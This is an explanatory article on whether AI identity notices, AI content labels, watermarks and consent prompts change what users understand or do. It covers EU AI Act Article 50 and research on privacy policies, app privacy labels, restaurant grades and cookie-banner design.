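# Whether mandated AI disclosures and consent prompts change anything for users

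## What the rules require and how a notice could change anything

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires a firm to tell people something and leaves the decision to them. Food labels, loan-cost statements and privacy policies all work this way. In the past few years, legislators have applied the same method to artificial intelligence (AI). Chatbots have to identify themselves as AI, some AI-made content has to carry a label, and companies have to ask before they use certain data. Much of the method's appeal is that it costs little and forbids almost nothing. However, a firm can comply fully without changing what people understand or do.

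The requirements take several forms. An AI-identity notice is a statement that the user is dealing with an AI, not a person, and a reminder is the same notice repeated at intervals during use. An AI label is a visible mark on a post, image, video or text showing that AI made or altered it. A machine-readable mark is a signal in the file, such as metadata or an imperceptible watermark, that lets a program detect that the content came from an AI. A consent prompt is a request the user must answer before a company uses data or an action goes ahead. Cookie banners are the most familiar kind. The newest is the permission prompt, in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as booking or buying for someone) asks to take a particular action.

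Notices, labels and marks only inform users. A prompt also stops users until they respond, so nearly everyone who wants to continue answers it. But a click is weak evidence that the person read the text above the button.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI passed in 2024, covers the identity notice, the label and the machine-readable mark. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply on the same day, but according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For now, Europeans who encounter the Act in daily life will probably see it as a notice or a label. Consent prompts come from privacy and data-protection law or, with AI agents, often from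 the developer's own design; Article 50 does not require asking permission for anything.

The article divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The table follows the consolidated legal text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
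|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are interacting with an AI | The use of AI is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the user's input |
| 50(3) | Deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by bodily traits | Tell the people exposed that the system is operating | None beyond crime-fighting |
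| 50(4) | Deployers who produce deepfakes, or text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility; a lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |

There is also an exception to all four duties, with some conditions, for systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. People must receive any required information "in a clear and distinguishable manner" no later than their first interaction or exposure.

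The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain what counts as clear. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but they are the best available guide to how regulators will read it. Under the guidelines, a banner near the input field reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is a good notice. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or saying generally that services on a website use AI. A watermark that only software can read does not count as informing a person.

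One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings: where users are children or elderly, where the system gives financial or health advice, or where people may form attachments to it, as with AI companions. A system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused during the conversation. AI agents must disclose what they are and whom they act for, and must identify themselves again to the person instructing them at key steps such as authorisation.

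#### Who escapes the duties

The exception for obvious AI use applies when the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission limits it to cases where such a person would have almost no doubt. A coding tool available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but a helpdesk chatbot does not. Providers cannot rely on the exception if the members of the public who can use the system include children or others for whom its nature is less obvious. The provider of a famous chatbot therefore probably still has to disclose that it is an AI, even if nearly all its users already know.

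The deployer's duties do not apply to private individuals whose use is purely personal. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, covers the case of someone who makes a deepfake of a politician at home and posts it on social media. That person need not label it, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts must. In both cases, the company behind the tool has to put a machine-readable mark in the file. Article 50 does not require a site that merely hosts other people's content to add a missing label, because the site is not a deployer. The Commission can only encourage such sites to preserve marks and labels, although separate EU platform law affects the largest ones.

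The rules define a deepfake broadly, as images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, that resemble "existing" people, objects, places or events, and that would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic depiction of an invented person counts, and the maker's intentions are irrelevant. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not count, because nobody would think it was real.

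#### Dates and fines

Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period for machine-readable marks, which ended on 2 December 2026, as the newsletter writer Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Identity notices and deepfake labels had no grace period. Content from before August doesn't need a label added retroactively, unless it is AI-written text on public matters that someone publishes now.

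Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them.

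#### Comparable rules elsewhere

Since July 2019, California has banned the use of bots that deceive people about being bots in order to sell them something or sway their vote. It added a law on companion chatbots in January 2026. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. China's labelling measures, in effect since September 2025, require visible labels on several kinds of AI-generated content and marks in the file's metadata, and make platforms partly responsible for checking for them.

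### From display to action

For a notice to affect its reader, six things have to happen in order:

1. The firm shows the notice.
2. The reader notices it.
3. The reader understands it.
4. It tells the reader something new.
5. The news changes a belief that bears on what the reader is doing, such as how far to trust an answer or whether a video records a real event.
6. The reader has something to do about it: another source to check, a person to ask for, a setting to change, a decision still open.

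Article 50 mostly concerns whether a notice is displayed, noticed and understood. The European Commission defines a clear notice as one that is "noticeable, easy to understand" and accessible. It rejects wording such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) because that describes the technology without telling users what it means for them. The Commission also advises keeping disclosures proportionate, partly to avoid habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. This advice is in tension with its call for reminders in risky settings, since repetition causes habituation. How many reminders are too many is an empirical question, and the guidelines set no limit.

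The exception for obvious AI use is the only part of the rules that depends on whether a notice tells people anything new. By reading that exception narrowly, the Commission has accepted that a great many people will be told something they already know. A decent argument for this is that a line of text takes almost no effort to read, and the one reader in fifty who had mistaken the chatbot for a person may gain a lot. But most identity notices, however well designed, will change nothing for most of their readers, who already know they are dealing with AI.

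Article 50 contains almost nothing about users' beliefs or actions. According to the European Commission, a company that uses emotion recognition on visitors must tell them so, but need not tell them what it is for. Article 50 also does not require firms to offer a human instead of the chatbot or to let anyone switch the system off. A customer who learns that the complaints line is an AI, and who has no other line to call, gains information but no new options.

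#### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the losses compound. Suppose a law requires a notice on a chatbot that gives financial advice, and firms show it to 60% of the users who ought to see it. Half of those users notice it. Half of the ones who notice it understand it. The notice has then got through to

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15,

or 15% of users. Suppose further that understanding the notice reduces by 10 percentage points the share of people who follow the advice without checking it. That figure already allows for those who knew beforehand, were unmoved, or had no way to check. Across all users the average effect is

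0.15 × 10 = 1.5 percentage points.

The 10 and the 1.5 can both be correct. A researcher who shows people the notice and makes sure they understand it will find a result near 10, while a regulator who compares all users before and after the law should expect one near 1.5, and may well be unable to tell it from zero. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether notices work could come from comparing results measured at different points along the chain.

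The arithmetic also helps compare possible improvements. Getting every firm to comply would raise the average from 1.5 points to 2.5. Making the notice impossible to overlook, with compliance still at 60%, would raise it to 3. If every firm displayed the notice and every user noticed and understood it, the average would reach 10. Raising it further would require changing what the notice tells people or what they can do next. If nearly everyone already knew what the notice says, the 10 would shrink towards zero, and making the notice more prominent would have almost no effect.

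This sum is a simplification. The people who notice a warning may be the cautious ones, who need it least. It also leaves out effects on people who never saw a notice, since a label on one picture can change how viewers judge the unlabelled picture beside it.

#### Marks that no one sees

A machine-readable mark requires more steps before the chain above can begin. It has to survive copying, cropping and re-uploading, software has to look for it, and a platform or curious viewer has to turn the result into something a person can read.

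The EU has tried to strengthen these early stages through a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Because no single technique is reliable enough, signatories generally have to use at least two, such as signed metadata and a watermark. They must offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge, and by 2 February 2027 their watermark detectors must work together, so that someone checking a suspicious image does not have to try each company's tool. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no watermark, which exempts much of what people read on social media. The code makes it more likely that content carries a detectable mark, but it does not require the sites where people see the content to check for one.

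### Four effects a notice might have

A notice that moves behaviour by 1.5 points may still have done its job, depending on what the job was.

The most modest aim of a notice is for users to know that they are dealing with an AI or that a video is synthetic. The next is to change what they do, so that they check the answer, decline the data request or don't share the clip. The European Commission combines these aims when it says identity notices should help people take informed decisions, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, so a fall in trust is not in itself a success. A patient who ignores sound advice because a label put them off is worse off than before. Average trust can therefore mislead in either direction. A notice that makes credulous users warier and anxious users calmer has worked, even though the average may not change.

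A disclosure rule can also change how a firm behaves, even if no user reads the disclosure. The clearest example in Article 50 is the exception for reviewed text. A publisher who does not want to print "AI-generated" above an article on public health can avoid the label by having a competent person examine the substance and by taking editorial responsibility. A spell-check does not qualify, and under the code the publisher needs a documented workflow as evidence of the review. If publishers respond by reviewing more of what they publish, readers benefit even though they see no label. Publishers might also respond by reviewing as little as they can. Machine-readable marks have a similar indirect use, since the European Commission counts regulators, researchers, journalists and platforms among those they serve. An experiment that shows labelled posts to volunteers would not measure any of these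 effects.

Another view is that people have a right to know, whatever they do with the knowledge. The European Commission uses this language when it explains why the exception for obvious cases must stay narrow, and it connects transparency with autonomy and human dignity. On this view, a caller deserves to know whether they are talking to an AI even if the call would have gone the same way. Findings about behaviour can't refute this, but evidence still matters, because a notice that nobody notices or understands leaves people as ignorant as they were. Of the steps in the chain, the right requires only that the notice be displayed, noticed and understood.

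The purposes the European Commission lists first are to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. It is therefore fair to judge the rules by whether they do this, rather than justify them by the right to know whenever these effects fail to appear.

### Measuring whether anything changed

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees the notice, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce was caused by the notice. However, these experiments often take place in artificial conditions. An audit checks whether firms display the required notices, but not how the notices affect readers. Usage data record what real people did, such as how many refused a prompt, but without a comparison group they cannot show that the prompt was the reason.

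Small effects are also hard to detect, so an experiment that finds no statistically significant difference doesn't show that the notice does nothing. In another invented example, a trial has 200 people in each group, and about half the people follow the chatbot's advice without checking it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends about 10 points either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with a true effect of 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point effect in the earlier example, the researchers would need about 17,400 people per group.

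An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful effect. The researchers choose in advance the smallest effect they would care about, say 3 points, and test whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction, usually by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −3 and +3. With 5,000 people per group and an estimate of 0.5, the interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.1, so they can conclude that any effect is smaller than 3 points. With 200 per group, the interval would extend about 8 points either side of the estimate, and they could not rule out a 3-point effect. The choice of 3 points is a policy judgement, not a statistical one. A regulator who thinks a 1-point effect across a hundred million users is worth having has no reason to treat such a result as decisive.

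## Privacy policies and terms of service

Websites have published privacy policies since the 1990s, which has given researchers time to study whether people read them. In the United States, the policies began as an alternative to legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, wanted companies to describe how they used personal data so that customers could choose between them. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) cites a 1998 report for the FTC, which found that 92% of US commercial websites collected data but only 14% gave comprehensive notice of their practices. The number of sites with a policy then rose every year, so the approach at least succeeded in getting companies to post policies.

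Terms of service and software licences are contracts that a company's lawyers write largely to protect the company. US law generally treats customers as having agreed to reasonable terms whether or not they read them.

### Who reads them

Economists had reason to hope that terms would be fair even if only a few buyers read them. A seller who can't tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer everyone the same terms. If enough careful buyers walk away from bad terms, the seller does better to improve them, which also benefits the careless buyers. Both courts and academics have relied on this argument, called the informed-minority hypothesis. In one numerical example from its proponents, about a third of buyers have to be informed for it to work.

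Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. A working-paper version (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) covers 66 companies and uses data from a panel of US households whose computers recorded every page they visited in January 2007. People opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, even though a one-second visit to the licence page was enough to count. They spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, when the average licence would have taken eight to ten minutes to read.

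The percentage is low partly because some visitors never meant to buy anything, but stricter definitions of a shopper barely raise it. Among visitors who started to check out, it was 0.17%. The researchers also estimated that adding a single buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would have cost a seller more than losing every customer who read the licence. This would probably still have been true if such readers were ten times as common.

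Reading was optional on these sites, and buyers could have learned about bad terms from reviews or friends. Shoppers were also somewhat more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that people look more often when they have reason to be suspicious. The Behavioural Insights Team, which tested clearer terms for the UK government, reports other estimates of how many people open terms or privacy policies, ranging from under 1% to roughly 20%, all below a third.

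In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates in a communications class to join NameDrop, an invented social network. A quick-join button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Under one clause, users "agree to immediately assign their first-born child" to the company (quoted in Sovern, *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*). Another covered sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms.

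Students joining a network for a class may be unusually careless. No court would enforce the clause about children, but a belief that absurd terms are unenforceable doesn't explain why people failed to notice them. Some people also skip the terms because of the button, since a prompt's design can affect the answer as much as its text does.

McDonald and Cranor worked out what diligent reading would cost. The median policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, and a typical adult reads about 250 words a minute. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. So:

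2,514 ÷ 250 ≈ 10 minutes per policy

10 minutes × 1,462 sites ≈ 244 hours a year.

The estimated reading time ranges from 181 to 304 hours a year, depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. The central figure is about 40 minutes a day, more than half the time Americans then spent online. Skimming for the answer to one simple question would still have taken 154 hours a year. The number of sites is the weakest input, because nobody had measured it over a full year and the researchers had to scale up from monthly and weekly figures. People may also care about only a handful of sites, such as those that hold their card details.

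Even so, given the estimated reading time, it is reasonable for people to ignore nearly all privacy policies. The FTC's original plan required customers to compare policies as well as read them, which McDonald and Cranor thought might double the hours. A chatbot can now summarise a policy in seconds, which would remove most of the reading time, but the user would still face the same terms and be unable to negotiate them.

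### Shorter and clearer notices

If length is the problem, companies could shorten their documents. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a standard warning box listing only terms that are both unfavourable and unexpected, with those that matter most to consumers first. Sellers could enforce such a term only if it appeared in the box. To keep the box short, they would have to leave out terms that met or exceeded expectations. Regulators have mostly preferred the milder approach of plain language and better layout.

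In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested whether privacy notices work better when they follow recommended practices such as clear titles, concrete examples and a readable font. Respondents took an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, a topic that gave them good reason to care about privacy. They saw one of six versions of the notice, which described the same policy but followed the recommended practices to different degrees, while a control group saw a blank screen. The changes had little or no effect on what respondents understood, what they were willing to reveal, or what rights they thought they had.

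The policy was bad for users, and in the clearest version the researchers told people outright that they would sell the data and give it to insurance companies. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. People who had seen a blank screen were also satisfied. Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that disclosure fails, so to forestall suspicion he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. That gives some protection against a biased reading of the results, but the setting could still have favoured their view, because people who have already agreed to take a survey may treat any notice as a formality.

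Inattention can't be the whole explanation, because clear wording also failed with people who did read. Strahilevitz and Kugler gave 1,441 Americans excerpts from Facebook's policy on facial recognition and Google's on scanning emails. Some read old versions that a judge had considered too vague, and others read explicit replacements. There was evidence that they read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference. Whichever version they read, many thought the practices highly intrusive and believed they had agreed to them. They seem to have judged what they had consented to from their experience of how companies behave rather than from the wording.

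Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the FTC, report a more encouraging result in *Cognitive Economic Curves*. They asked 300 people to make 36 decisions each about whether to accept or reject an imaginary app's privacy policy. Every policy covered five practices that participants had to watch for, such as using the phone's location. A policy was good if it allowed at most two of them, and half of all policies were good. Some policies also contained ten irrelevant items, and some were written in long legal paragraphs instead of short separate lines.

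Rejecting a policy always gave participants a 50% chance of an $8 prize. In the rounds with the highest stakes, accepting a good policy guaranteed the prize and accepting a bad one ruled it out. Participants chose better when the text was succinct instead of written in a wordy legal style, and leaving out ten irrelevant items helped even more. The irrelevant items led people to reject good policies, while the wordiness led them to accept bad ones.

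This result is consistent with Ben-Shahar and Chilton's. Bucher and colleagues told participants what to look for, paid them to find it and made them scroll to the end before they could answer. Clear writing helps people understand under those conditions, but ordinary users get none of that assistance, and a shorter notice does not by itself give them a reason to read it. A regulator could fairly use this kind of test to choose between two drafts of a notice, but the test would not predict how much either draft would change behaviour on a real website.

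#### App-store privacy labels

The largest real-world trial of short notices is in the app stores. Apple has required privacy labels since December 2020, and Google introduced a similar "Data safety" section in 2022. Both summarise what data an app collects and why, in a standard format like a nutrition label. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, interviewed 24 iPhone users and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure hindered them. Users also complained that the labels weren't connected to the settings that would have let them act on the information. Twenty-four interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but they show that a short label can still be hard to use.

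Developers fill in the labels themselves, and many get them wrong. *See No Evil* (Mozilla Foundation, 2023) compared the Google labels of 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. A discrepancy doesn't show which document is false. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) tested what iPhone apps actually did. Among apps labeled as collecting no data, about four in five contained tracking software, and roughly two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain when first opened. Accuracy matters more as notices become easier to read, because hardly anyone relies on the details of a long privacy policy, but a user might well choose an app because its label says "Data Not Collected".

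### The argument against disclosure as a method

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) surveyed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and much else. They argued that mandated disclosure fails because it depends on a long series of unlikely successes by lawmakers, firms and the public. The findings above could also support a weaker conclusion, that companies and regulators need to try harder.

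They begin with the number of notices. Any one document may be too long, but even short documents add up. They imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the warnings on his vitamins and the sticker on his toaster to the terms of an airline's website. The reading takes up his leisure time and doesn't improve his decisions. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), a later essay by the same pair in The Regulatory Review, gives a real example. A US regulator redesigned its mortgage form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But borrowers signing for a loan receive at least 50 forms, often more than a hundred pages in total. No single agency can reduce that total, and each notice lawmakers add leaves less attention for the others.

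Users who do stop to read a policy may not understand it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite US figures from the 1990s according to which more than 40 million adults were functionally illiterate and another 50 million had marginal literacy. Financial-privacy notices required a third- or fourth-year college reading level. Numbers are even harder for readers. In a group of women with above-average literacy, only 16% could answer three basic questions, such as what 1% of 1,000 is. Simpler words help less than one might expect, because a technical term often stands for a complicated idea, and explaining it in everyday language makes the document longer.

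People who understand a disclosure must also get it when they can use it. Chris's garage phones with a price for the repair, which he understands and wants to know. The price seems high, but his car is already in the workshop and he can hardly tow it elsewhere, so he agrees. In other cases the information comes too early. Studies of medical consent found that patients could later recall about a third of the basic facts when asked open questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure does harm when it takes the place of regulation that would work better. They also say that nothing necessarily has to replace disclosure.

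The point about accumulation is the most persuasive and the hardest to test, because an experiment on one notice leaves out all the others. The point about literacy applies much less to a single line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" than to a mortgage. "Fails" is too strong for some of the evidence. Bakos and colleagues mention a study of the US Truth in Lending Act, which made lenders state interest rates in a standard way. The share of families who could estimate their own rate accurately rose from about 14% before the law to 21% after it. The gain was modest, and the law may not have caused all of it.

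### What notices can do without careful readers

In *Against Notice Skepticism*, Calo (2012) objects that the critics have judged all notice by its worst form. He argues that a notice need not use words. For example, electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians may not hear them coming, but an artificial engine noise warns them. Similarly, a website's design could make people feel observed when they are, so that they reveal information more carefully.

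Calo also distinguishes a general statement from a notice that arrives when users can act on it. Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011), he pointed to the standard clause saying that a company may hand over data in response to lawful requests, which does very little for anyone. A company could instead warn users when an email is about to turn 180 days old, after which US investigators needed only a subpoena to get it. It could also tell the target of a subpoena in time to fight it.

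Calo's idea of experience as notice answers the complaints about length and timing well, but it is partly a proposal for research. Calo argues that it deserves further study before regulators give up on notice. Engine noise works as a warning because everyone already knows what it means, but no sound or colour conveys as naturally that a company will sell someone's answers to an insurer.

*Notice After Notice-and-Consent* offers a more pragmatic defence, arguing that it would be imprudent to discard notices when technology is becoming harder to understand and American politics offers little hope of stricter privacy laws. That would be convincing if unread notices were harmless. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found in four studies that clauses people had ignored when signing still affected them badly after they discovered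 that the seller had deceived them. Together with Strahilevitz and Kugler's result, this suggests that an unread document can protect a company by making customers think they agreed.

#### Pressure on firms

Disclosure might also change how firms behave. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Orts argues that having to collect and publish information can make a company examine itself, and cites fuel-economy figures and greenhouse-gas reports as likely successes. He also accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of confusing text that lawyers include to protect a company, such as much of Apple's iTunes terms, with information that a government has chosen for the public's benefit. The failure of the protective text is little evidence that government-chosen disclosures fail. This objection also applies to the software licences, but it is weaker for privacy policies, whose purpose is to inform.

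Privacy policies give regulators something to enforce. McDonald and Cranor explain that US companies did not at first have to publish one, but the FTC could act against companies that broke the promises in their policies. That threat also gives lawyers a reason to write policies that promise very little.

Restaurant hygiene grades were long the best evidence that disclosure can improve what firms do. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest inspection. The card is close to an ideal notice because it shows a single letter, an inspector assigns the grade, and customers see it at the door, when they can still eat somewhere else. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also compared the county's hospital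 admissions for foodborne illness with those in the rest of California and attributed a fall of about 20% to the grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, retested the health result with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards, so illness there was unusually high beforehand and fell as the outbreak passed. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

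The re-analysis removes the main evidence that the cards made anyone healthier, but it doesn't show that diners ignored them. Inspection scores did rise, perhaps because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became reluctant to give a B that would drive customers away. Disclosure probably can put pressure on firms, but a better score on the disclosed measure is poor evidence that the public is better off.

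### AI companies' privacy policies

Chatbot users often type things they would not post on a social network, so the companies' policies cover unusually sensitive material. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The data could include health information and uploaded files. The policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices.

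The companies left information out of these policies, so a user could not learn it from them even with 244 free hours or a chatbot to do the reading. King and colleagues analysed documents and did not test what users understood. But if chatbot users resemble the people who read Facebook's and Google's policies in Strahilevitz and Kugler's study, many will assume they have agreed to whatever the company does with their conversations, however vague its policy.

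## Cookie banners

Hardly anyone opens a privacy policy, but almost everyone who browses the web from Europe has answered a cookie banner. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies keep track of a shopping basket, while others let advertising companies recognise the same browser on thousands of sites. The banner asks permission for the second kind, and companies can count the answers. Quantcast, a large supplier of banners, announced in 2018 that more than 90% of users consented. Later experiments suggest that consent rates depend at least as much on the banner's design as on users' preferences.

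### What EU law requires

Since a 2009 amendment, the EU's ePrivacy Directive has required sites to get consent before storing or reading anything on a visitor's device that isn't strictly necessary for the service the visitor asked for. Cookies for logins and shopping baskets are exempt, but advertising cookies are not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent. It must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it through a clear affirmative act.

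According to *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), a site may not treat scrolling as agreement, tick boxes in advance or begin tracking before the user answers. It must also name the companies that will receive the data and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The French regulator and a taskforce of European regulators say that refusing must take no more effort than accepting, according to *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026). *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google received a €150 million fine for putting the refusal option behind an extra click.

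A site that stores only necessary cookies needs no banner, but most commercial sites use visitor statistics, embedded videos or targeted advertisements, which usually bring cookies that need consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that 62.1% of 6,579 popular European websites displayed a banner after the GDPR took effect, up from 46.1% in January 2018. A later scan in *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) detected banners on about 47% of the 10,000 most popular sites that it could reach from Germany.

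### Same button, opposite answer

Utz and colleagues tested banner designs on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. They first varied the banner's position. When it was a box in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 2.9% for a thin bar at the top of the screen, probably because the box covered the text people had come to read.

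The next experiment varied the choices. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each and a button to submit. For half of them, the boxes were already ticked. Among visitors who answered, 83.55% of the 1,380 with pre-ticked boxes accepted everything, compared with 0.16% (two people) of the 1,239 with empty boxes.

Visitors got the different versions in rotation, so the two groups should have been alike. If they were, at least 83 in every 100 people who answered would have had a different result with the other version. Cookiebot, another banner supplier, gave the researchers records of about three million answers on 2,000 websites, where 98.84% accepted when the boxes were ticked in advance and 5.59% when they were empty. Cookiebot's customers chose their own designs, so this comparison is not an experiment, but it makes it unlikely that the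 German site was an outlier.

When the site offered two equally prominent buttons, more visitors accepted cookies than declined them, so it would be wrong to conclude that almost nobody is willing to accept them. Most people seem to have pressed whatever would clear the screen, and the default then determined whether that counted as consent. Of 61 people who had clicked on a notice and answered a short survey, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them. The survey received only 110 responses in all, so it may over-represent people with strong feelings about banners.

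The wording mattered much less. Saying that the site "collects your data" instead of "uses cookies" made only a small difference, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on how many people responded.

### Hiding the reject button

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues audited 680 British websites that used one of five leading consent platforms. They tested whether each site required an explicit action to consent, made rejecting everything take no more clicks than accepting it, and left all optional boxes unticked. Pre-ticked boxes were already illegal at the time. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three of these minimum tests. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and a sixth counted visiting the site as consent. Where sites listed the outside companies that would receive data, the median number of companies was 315.

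The audit counted clicks but did not assess colours, button sizes or the quality of the explanations, so true compliance was probably lower. The figures are also seven years old, and regulators have been more active since.

Nouwens and colleagues measured the effect of a missing reject button on 40 people in the United States, where real banners were rarer and would interfere less. A browser extension showed participants consent pop-ups on the sites they visited during their normal browsing. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 29 for the pop-up that blocked the page). Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points, but people rarely looked for such details themselves, and 93% of interactions never left the first page. The participants were mostly young and university-educated,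 and many came from a computer science mailing list, so they were probably better than average at finding a hidden option.

A much larger experiment used the same method. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 American Chrome users install an extension, sent them to 20 chosen websites and then followed their ordinary browsing for a week. For each person and site, the extension picked one of six banners at random. It passed the user's answer on to the website where possible, so the choice had real consequences. The neutral banner showed "accept all", "reject all" and "settings" together, without highlighting any of them.

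During ordinary browsing, 61% of responses to the neutral banner accepted everything, 14% rejected everything and 22% closed the banner without choosing. Hiding the reject button lowered rejections by 9.4 points, or about two-thirds. On the assigned sites, it lowered them by 17.8 points from a starting level of 24%. Acceptance rose by only 5 to 8 points, because some people who could no longer see "reject all" closed the banner or picked individual settings instead. The smaller study found a rise of 22 points. Part of the difference may come from the close button, which gave reluctant users another way to avoid accepting.

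Purely visual tricks had little effect. Placing "accept all" at the top added at most 3.8 points, and greying out the other options made no detectable further difference.

The researchers also hid the accept button, and acceptance on the assigned sites fell from 65% to about 19%. When they hid the reject button instead, about 6% still refused. Going through the settings took roughly four extra seconds. On these figures, only about a quarter of responses reflected a preference, in either direction, strong enough for the person to spend four more seconds on it. The true share would be higher if the unfamiliar layout confused some people, as it may have. Still, the weakness of most preferences helps explain how such small obstacles can have such large effects.

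#### When money is at stake

Designs like the hidden reject button are dark patterns, which steer people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested them on a paid offer, which people may take more seriously than cookies. They told a representative sample of Americans that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan, then varied how hard it was to decline. Participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged them, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

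In the control group, 11% accepted the plan. According to slides by Strahilevitz (2022), mild dark patterns raised this to 26% and aggressive ones to 42%. Some people in the aggressive condition abandoned the experiment, and counting them as refusals lowers the 42% to 37%. Even the mild version more than doubled acceptance of something people thought they would pay for, so indifference can't be the only reason dark patterns work. The experiment is not direct evidence about cookies, however.

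### Whether sites obey a refusal

A refusal matters only if the website acts on it. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026), an audit from November, sites with a banner made an average of 43.4 requests to known trackers before the visitor answered, 44.5 after the visitor refused, and 218.5 after the visitor accepted.

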